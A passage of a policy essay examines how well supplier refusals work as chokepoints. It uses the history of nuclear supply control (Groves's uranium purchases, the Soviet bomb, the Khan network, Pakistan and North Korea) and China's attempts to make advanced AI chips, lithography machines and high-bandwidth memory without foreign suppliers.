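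Rubber was a harder case than food or bearings. *Rubber Famine* (2025), a working paper on the American war economy, notes that rubber had no good substitute in several critical uses, above all tyres, which took 70 percent of the supply. According to American Affairs, Washington had thought the risk of losing its Asian rubber too small to justify an expensive synthetic rubber programme, and had stockpiled instead. But rubber itself could be made synthetically. Germany got nearly all of its wartime supply from four synthetic plants, and the United States later built a large synthetic industry. Anyone planning to rely on a veto would therefore do well to check whether the input has ever been made by a different method, even at a much higher price.

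If nobody else has made the input before, the delay depends largely on how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. A new team can't learn from a stolen blueprint why its early attempts failed. Experienced engineers take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a refusal to supply machines will not delay the builder as long if it can hire those engineers.

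The number of specialised sub-suppliers also matters. Suppose a machine needs parts from several companies that all refuse to sell, and the builder has an 80 percent chance of replacing each one within five years. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of replacing all of them in time is 33 percent with five companies and 11 percent with ten. Money helps less than one might expect, because the builder has to wait for the slowest replacement even if it works on all of them at once.

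Production experience also keeps established makers such as TSMC ahead. In a common model, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20 percent per doubling, a company that has made 1,000 units can make the next for about 11 percent of what the first one cost. A newcomer starts at the full cost and with more defects. A government can pay the difference, but the newcomer still needs time to make the units.

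By all of these measures, gallium is a poor long-term chokepoint and EUV lithography is a good one. But a second builder of EUV machines would probably need less than the two decades the first developers took, because it would already know that the method works.

A refusal to sell can shorten the delay it causes by giving a new local firm customers. While the best supplier is willing to sell, few manufacturers will buy a worse machine from an inexperienced local firm. Once that supplier refuses, they have no better choice, and the local firm gets the orders it needs to gain experience.

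## Nuclear weapons: the longest test of supply control

Since 1944, governments have tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to more states by withholding materials, equipment and knowledge. They began with uranium, one of Rönn's main examples of an input that a reckless builder could not get alone. A nuclear weapon needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, and reactors make plutonium from uranium, so both routes start with uranium ore. Anyone who controlled all the ore would have a supplier veto over every nuclear programme in the world.

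### Buying up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He wanted that kind of control, but first he had to find out where the uranium was. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he set up a secret survey whose staff read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and to thorium, another possible source of bomb material. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

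The Trust's most important purchase was the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, to which the Belgian government gave it exclusive rights. The Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to deny the Soviet Union their uranium and thorium.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter dated 3 December, reported how far this had got. He sorted the world's uranium by how soon, and at what cost, anyone could use it:

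| Uranium supply | Share under the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not given |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that mines could soon exploit | 60% | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves judged Soviet resources "far inferior" and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also saw "no possibility" of the Trust gaining complete control over the world's ore through purchases or political means.

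The famous figure of 97 percent is therefore the most favourable of the three. The Trust's share fell to about a third against a rival who could wait ten years and ignore cost. A share is also the wrong measure of a veto, because a builder needs a certain amount of uranium, however small a part of world output. Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. To stop the Soviet Union, the Trust had to keep the Soviet stock below roughly that amount.

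### Where the Soviet ore came from

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after Groves wrote his letter.

The Soviet Union started its atomic project with almost no uranium. In May 1945 its main atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. That month, Soviet physicists were searching defeated Germany for more. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found company records of a shipment of several hundred tons. They had a manager of the company arrested, and after a night in the custody of Soviet military counterintelligence, he said the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the tenth the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a leather tannery. Another Soviet team found nearly 100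 tons at a factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, later put the total from Germany at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. Even without the weight of the other elements in those compounds, this was well over twice Groves's minimum, and the Soviets had most of it before Groves wrote his letter. The first Soviet research reactor used 46 tons of uranium and the first plutonium production reactor used 150, so the uranium from Germany was enough to start both. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo. The Trust had bought the future output of the Congolese mine, but it could not recover ore that had already been sold.

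The Soviet Union then secured uranium mines. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, describes how the Red Army occupied the old mines at Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves's letter, the two governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium. Its main terms resembled those of the Western agreement with Belgium, which Stalin knew about from his spies and which Zeman suggests may have served as a model. The richest uranium deposits in Europe lay across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, though nobody had yet recognised them in August 1945. Most of the ore for the early Soviet programme came from these two areas, while engineers spent years building roads and mines at remote deposits in Central Asia.

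The Soviet government did disregard costs, the condition under which Groves had said his forecast would fail. In 1948 nearly half of the 7,966 people working at Jáchymov were German prisoners of war. When there were no longer enough of them, the Czechoslovak government sent convicts. By January 1950 it had 3,980 convicts in the mines, about two-fifths of them political prisoners. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* attributes the speed of the Soviet programme partly to the use of millions of prisoners to mine uranium and build nuclear facilities.

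### Why the forecast failed

Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, that American intelligence agencies, scientists and military leaders broadly agreed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953. In 1948, Groves told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union had too little precision industry and too few skilled workers and scientists to come close to what the Manhattan Project had achieved.

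Houghton blames the error mainly on how the United States gathered and analysed intelligence. During the war, a single organisation under Groves had correctly established how far behind the German bomb project was. After the war the government broke up much of its intelligence service. The operations units of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, had 10,390 people at the end of September 1945, and their new director expected to have 1,913 by December. Several departments then collected scraps of information about the Soviet project without combining them. Their analysts filled the gaps by assuming that the Soviet Union would need about as long as the Americans or Germans would have. The planners of the Schweinfurt raids had made a similar mistake by judging German factories by American ones.

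Unlike the Americans before them, Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and spies had given them detailed descriptions of one.

The ore shortage did matter. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year. If Kurchatov was right, the Trust might have delayed the Soviet test until about 1950 if the physicists had never found the tannery. That would still have been three years earlier than the Americans forecast. Seeking a monopoly may have been worthwhile to gain a year or so, but American leaders were wrong to plan as though it had gained them eight.

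Suddenly refusing to sell an obscure material also reveals that it has become valuable, as Groves understood well. In 1943, before the Trust existed, a Soviet purchasing agent ordered a few hundred pounds of uranium compounds from American companies. Officials turned the order down because uranium was on a list of scarce materials, but Groves stepped in to let it through. He reasoned that a refusal would show the Soviet government how far the American project had got, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

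### From ore to equipment and inspections

As prospectors found more uranium around the world, governments shifted their attention to the equipment that turns it into weapon material. The two most important kinds are enrichment plants, which make uranium suitable for power stations or weapons, often with machines called gas centrifuges, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

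Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* recounts that in 1954 the United States ruled against Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany. An early American report, which the Wilson Center has published, warned that the centrifuge could put nuclear weapons within reach of 20 to 30 more countries. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American officials set out in 1960 to persuade their European allies to keep centrifuge research secret and under export controls. The allies agreed that year.

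The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, added a promise by the buyers not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The promise bound every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested weapons before 1967 and could keep them for the time being. Through checks called safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that members do not divert material from their declared reactors and plants to weapons.

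India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven supplier countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The founders included the Soviet Union as well as the United States and its allies, so Cold War rivals worked together to restrict sales to third countries. Both sides already had nuclear weapons, and neither gained from their spread. The group now has 48 members, which agree on lists of goods that they will export only under certain conditions. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

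This is about as close as governments have come to a joint supplier veto, but each member still decides on its own exports, and the guidelines are not legally binding. In 2008 members exempted India, whose test had led to the group's creation, after the United States pressed for a nuclear trade agreement with it. Sellers of civil nuclear technology have mixed motives. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) lists preventing proliferation and promoting the American nuclear industry among the goals of American cooperation agreements.

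IAEA inspections also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran for years, because the programme had no obvious links to the facilities Iraq had declared (Carlson, 2022). After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, suppliers extended their lists to many ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use, and the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

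### Kemp's case against supply control

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, thinks these controls no longer address the main problem. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly every state can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could catch. He based this on the history of centrifuge programmes and on once-secret American and British government studies. His team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

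Kemp's abstract counts 20 countries, while MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with him, refers to 21 programmes. The figures are consistent if one country ran two programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, adds that 14 countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his reply, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 had no outside help. Both numbers are about two-thirds of the total, but they measure different things, since a small programme may still receive some help from abroad.

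Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1950s, a centrifuge programme needed industry's best tools. The machines needed for a simple weapons programme have hardly changed since then, but ordinary factories have become much better, so once-rare tools are now common. This kind of chokepoint disappears even if every supplier keeps refusing to sell. AI chips are different as long as the danger comes from the newest models, because a builder then has to catch up with technology that keeps improving. If an older generation of chips is enough to do serious harm, Kemp's reasoning applies to AI chips too.

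Kemp found one or two countries, Libya and possibly Iraq, that seem to have failed because their political and bureaucratic institutions could not run a research programme. Export controls can make this weakness worse, since a badly run programme that cannot buy a part will also struggle to make it. Kemp would therefore keep the controls, which also hinder better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, but he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek weapons.

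The twenty countries had all taken up centrifuge work, so they are not a random sample of the world, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and good engineers. Their success shows that a capable state does not need the suppliers' permission. It is weaker evidence that most developing countries could do the same, and Libya's failure is evidence against that. Kemp also recognises, as Jenkins notes, that controls delay even a successful builder, because it has to develop the technology at home and solve the problems that come up.

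### Why so few states have the bomb

If so many countries could build nuclear weapons, supply control can be only part of the reason so few did. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might have them within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) counted nine nuclear-armed states in all. They also cite a less famous forecast from the same year, in which the US Defense Department expected eight new nuclear states. Six states have built weapons since then (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. The record is therefore far better than Kennedy warned, but only slightly better than his own officials expected.

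Nevertheless, only ten countries have ever built the bomb, whereas 31 had enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some point between 1939 and 2012. At least half of the twenty countries in Kemp's study must therefore have stopped short of a weapon. Withholding centrifuges cannot explain why those countries stopped, because they already had them.

Many states stopped pursuing nuclear weapons because they did not need them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the states that explored them without going much further, and Brazil and Argentina among those that made a limited attempt. None of these states seems to have had a strong enough reason to continue. Kemp adds that most states value good economic and political relations with the rest of the world more than a bomb,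 at least while nobody threatens their survival.

Treaty promises probably helped too. Jenkins pointed out in 2014 that nearly every state had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that only nine were known or suspected to have cheated. By his count, all of those except Iraq and Syria gave up well short of a weapon. He seems to leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, secretly worked on a bomb and withdrew in 2003. Even counting North Korea, most cheaters stopped. But a state that does not want nuclear weapons has little reason to refuse to sign, so the treaty's large membership partly reflects restraint that already existed.

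Dependence on other countries has also restrained states, though often not in the way Rönn describes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with civil nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons, even though nuclear power gives them more of the necessary skills. One reason is that foreign partners are more likely to notice a secret weapons project in such a country. Another is that a country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions, since it may need foreign fuel, parts and loans to keep them running. Suppliers to the civil programme can therefore put pressure on a weapons programme that does not use their products.

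Allies have even more to withdraw than suppliers do. Gene Gerzhoy, cited in a Stanton Foundation research memo, argues that the United States thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions by casting doubt on American military protection. South Korea gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s when the United States threatened their alliance and persuaded France not to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. The memo also cites an earlier article by Miller on what he calls the secret success of sanctions. He argues that the threat of American sanctions mostly deters states that depend on the United States, so those states never start a weapons programme. The states that do start have little to lose or doubt the threat, which is why the sanctions governments impose so often fail.

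The available evidence therefore suggests that restraint came mostly from motives, alliances and norms, at least among industrial countries. Supply control probably mattered more for states with weaker industries. Its effect is hardest to judge for countries that never tried to build a weapon, because a government that rejected a programme because of its cost would leave almost no trace of having been deterred. Export controls raise that cost, and in 1963 the Defense Department listed cost among the factors that might deter states.

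### How imports slowed and exposed programmes

The best evidence for supply control comes from states that tried to get around it. Their best-known supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned home to Pakistan, built a network of foreign suppliers for its nuclear programme, and later sold equipment and plans to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

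Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed proliferation overall, although many accounts describe it as a disaster for supply control. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and his copy of the plans was incomplete and inaccurate. He also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, so his engineers did not know the reasons for many design choices. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine of its own and had to change its plans. Kemp estimates that the design Pakistan ended up with took six years to complete, while simpler machines that countries developed themselves took an average of two.

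Khan's customers had the same problems. He said himself that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how. The states that most wanted foreign help were often the least able to use it.

Buying from abroad also exposed these programmes, because the customers all needed the same parts and intelligence agencies could tell from an order what a country was doing. By 2000, American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they followed a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the German-owned *BBC China*, stopped on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme later that year. What the agencies learned about the centrifuges also helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

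Montgomery's claim that the network slowed proliferation depends on what its customers would have done without it. Libya would probably have made no progress on its own, so the network wasted its time and money and exposed its programme. Iran is less clear, since even a poor design may have let it start sooner than its own engineers could have. And Pakistan did get the bomb. There is stronger evidence that refusals pushed buyers into a black market that foreign agencies could watch. That helps only if an agency is watching and its government is willing to act, and it doesn't help against a state that makes its own parts. Kemp warns that such a centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect.

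### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea were both poor when they began, and both kept going despite foreign pressure. They needed far longer than the first two nuclear powers:

| State | Programme began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1949 | 6 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1998 | 26 |
| North Korea | About 1980 | 2006 | About 26 |

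These figures overstate how long Pakistan was held back. It could probably have assembled a bomb by the second half of the 1980s, about fifteen years after it began. It tested in May 1998, only after India tested earlier that month.

Pakistan had a strong motive to build a bomb. It started its programme soon after losing a war to India, which had helped Pakistan's eastern half break away as Bangladesh. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said years earlier that his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. Pakistan first planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggests that American pressure on suppliers of reprocessing technology may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment instead. If so, Pakistan responded to the refusal by switching to a substitute,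 much as Olson's work on wartime shortages would predict.

The refusal also did not hold. The United States cut off most aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington, which needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance, soon resumed aid on a larger scale. It cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left, and withheld fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for, but this pressure came too late. China had also reportedly given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. Pakistan was therefore never entirely without outside support, and for most of the decisive years the United States, which was best placed to punish it, put its help in Afghanistan ahead of stopping the programme.

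North Korea came closer to working alone, although the Soviet Union had trained many of its scientists and given it a small research reactor in the 1960s. It later built a larger reactor itself, modelled on a British design from the 1950s. That reactor started up in 1986 and produced the plutonium for its first bombs. The country had its own uranium, so nobody could withhold ore. Khan's network later helped it with enrichment, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, and Montgomery concludes that Khan did not materially speed up North Korea's progress.

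North Korea also handled its imports better than Iran or Libya did. It chose a better design from Pakistan and quickly switched to making the parts at home, probably by 2009. It had earlier ordered some telltale parts from abroad, and Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this warning better.

The longest interruption came from a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, nearly a third of the time North Korea took to reach a first test, and ended when the deal collapsed in 2002. Supplier countries secured the freeze by offering goods instead of withholding them, although the threat of sanctions, and possibly of war, helped bring about the deal.

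North Korea built nuclear weapons, but its people and economy suffered for it. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people. The weapons programme was not the main cause, but the government kept funding it while people starved. After the first test, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions, which by 2017 banned most of the country's main exports. That year North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test, by far its largest. Enforcement has weakened since. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

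## China's attempt to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers

China is now also trying to get around a supplier veto, with far more money and engineers than Pakistan or North Korea had. American export controls have cut it off from the best AI chips, much of the equipment for making them, and high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies have worked on substitutes for all of these, with very uneven results. The evidence varies in quality because some projects are secret and the companies that publicise their work have reasons to exaggerate.

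### Getting more out of old machines

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV lithography machines. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale to China in 2019, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML has never delivered one there. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The most useful are immersion machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. Even these cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times. This method, called multipatterning, takes more machine time, and each extra exposure can introduce errors.

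In this way SMIC makes chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. (The number is now a label and no longer the size of any part of the chip.) Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

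SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips* describes its yields as low and its costs as high, without giving a figure. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, seems to be planning around the problem. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The new Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two processors measure only about 400 square millimetres each. If defects fall on a wafer at random, then

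yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the processor. Suppose 40 percent of the larger processors worked. At the same defect rate, 58 percent of the smaller ones would.

### Home-built DUV machines

SMIC needs more immersion machines to expand. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the company as Aishengna, a state-owned firm that had absorbed engineers from two older lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The name came from one anonymous source, who also said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

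ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so five would be less than 4 percent of its output. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the first Chinese machines will go to factories for trials, not for volume production. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published the new machine's speed or how accurately it aligns layers. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Alignment matters especially in multipatterning, where a slight shift between exposures can ruin the pattern.

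Tom's Hardware also reports that many critical parts still come from Japan, and that late deliveries limit Aishengna to about five machines this year. However, SMEE said in November 2026 that more than 90 percent of the key components in its own chipmaking systems were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The two reports may describe different machines. But even at 90 percent, a foreign supplier of one irreplaceable part could still halt production by withholding it.

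Materials are a further weakness. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV lithography needs, and the leading suppliers are Japanese.

### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team finished it early that year, according to a summary by TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm. The machine produces EUV light but had not made any working chips at the time of the report, and as of August 2026 it had yet to expose a wafer. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

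This prototype depends heavily on foreign suppliers. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them. Former ASML engineers work on the project under false names, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. One of Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. So the refusal to sell machines did not stop engineers from bringing their tacit knowledge to the project. But Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* says the project has struggled to match the precision of Western suppliers' optical systems.

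All these accounts are based on the same Reuters investigation. Reuters used several sources and reported failures as well as successes, which makes its account more credible than a company announcement. However, no outside expert has examined the machine.

Most recently, Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026. The company says the device has 90 percent domestic components. Its product page lists an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not confirm that the listed model was the one on display. Staff at the exhibition estimated that mass production is three to five years away.

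Langdao's 15 watts is 6 percent of the about 250 watts ASML needed for its first EUV machines for volume production, and 2.5 percent of the roughly 600 watts ASML's light sources deliver today. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that ASML is working towards 1,000 watts. A wafer needs a certain dose of light, so with the same mirrors and coating, an exposure that takes one second at 600 watts would take 40 seconds at 15. Another Chinese group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached around 100 watts with a different method, which is a sixth of ASML's current level.

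The light source also has to run for months without its output drifting. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, lists both power and long-term stability as major engineering challenges. Besides the light source, a lithography machine needs mirrors, moving stages that carry the wafer, and software to control them.

### Dates that measure different things

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, asked South Korean specialists about Langdao's announcement, and they doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production. He suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions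 are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract more funding.

Analysts at the bank UBS reached a similar conclusion from patents. They judged China's EUV work to be about where ASML's was in 2004, fifteen years before mass production, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

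The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China might make 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines. The first estimate is based on the 23 years between 1997, when Western companies began commercial EUV development, and 2020, when TSMC used the machines for 5-nanometre chips. The same gap gives 2038 if China began in 2015, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The second is based on the Shenzhen prototype of 2025, which resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037–2039.

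| Source of the date | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Not given | First working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the prototype | Not given | First working chips by 2030 |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | Not given | Light source in mass production, 2029–2031 |
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing, 2028–2031 | No viable machine before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7-nanometre production, 2032–2038 | Commercial 5-nanometre production, 2037–2044 |
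| Korean specialists | Not given | Doubtful before 2036 |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different milestones as the same. ASML's EUV machines could print something in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019. Similarly, China could produce a working chip in 2030 but still lack a commercially useful EUV machine in 2040.

The later dates seem more reliable for when China could make large numbers of AI chips, but they depend on the experience of one company, ASML. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its work on xenon before it settled on tin droplets. China's third national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is among its targets. AI could also speed up the software and simulation work, and AI Futures Project treats the size of that effect as a large source of uncertainty. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and TRUMPF, which already led their fields,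 and on TSMC as a demanding customer, while Chinese toolmakers have weaker suppliers and customers.

A government might also accept a machine that no commercial chipmaker would buy. The Soviet Union similarly mined uranium ore at a cost that Groves had thought prohibitive. But a first bomb needed a limited amount of material, whereas an AI developer near the frontier needs hundreds of thousands of chips. If a machine is 40 times slower than a commercial one, the builder needs 40 of them to match its output.

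### Other equipment and design software

China has advanced much further with machines that are easier to make. Chinese factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. The domestic share passed 40 percent for machines that etch patterns or deposit thin films, and reached 25 percent for measuring instruments. It was 18 percent for lithography machines, mostly those used for older chips and for packaging. These figures come from an interested party and measure purchases rather than performance. Still, the Chinese toolmaker Naura has become the world's fifth largest by sales, which suggests that its equipment works.

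Export controls probably brought these companies customers, but they helped Chinese lithography makers less. Chinese chipmakers could still buy many of ASML's less advanced machines, and China provided about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. SMEE, meanwhile, sold hardly any of its 90-nanometre model. The government now requires at least 50 percent of the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic, so Aishengna will have customers regardless of the quality of its machines.

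The foreign machines already installed in Chinese factories remain a weakness because they need spare parts and maintenance. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would stop suppliers from servicing immersion machines at five leading Chinese companies. Chinese factories have been preparing for a loss of service by using outside engineers and buying parts from unofficial sellers. A supplier of complicated machines can therefore keep some power over a factory after the sale, though much less than before it.

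The evidence on whether China can replace foreign suppliers is weakest for design software. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing 14-nanometre and older chips, which are several generations behind what a leading AI chip needs. According to TrendForce, Chinese industry leaders wrote in a journal article in early 2026 that American policy still held them back in design software, wafers and manufacturing equipment. But the United States lifted its 2025 restrictions on design software within weeks, so nobody has tested how long China's designers could manage without the American tools.

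### Memory is the tightest limit

For now, high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production of AI chips more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and has tried to work out where the memory for them comes from:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
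| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's plans, but the mix is uncertain. If the mix is roughly right, only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

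The other half illustrate substitution as Olson described it. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text. This stage takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data, so slower memory slows it down less. Huawei puts the scarce fast memory in the 950DT, which does work that needs it more.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. Chinese versions are about two generations behind the best, though output is growing fast. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would therefore produce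 about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 (11 × 9 = 99 times less). Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's total.

### How good the chips are and how many there are

Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion calculations per second in a low-precision number format common in AI, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. In a somewhat more precise format, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Based on these comparisons, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is about four years behind, and they expect the gap to stay that size until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's roadmap for 2026 showed a new chip with less computing power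 than its existing best. A move from processors made by TSMC to smaller ones made by SMIC would explain the drop.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 of its Ascend chips closely enough to work almost as one machine, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 to provide as much as 23 million. Huawei's chips would therefore provide just under 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6 percent under Epoch AI's most generous assumptions. These estimates rely on public reports and technical specifications because Huawei does not disclose its production. The gap is probably wider in practice because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier.

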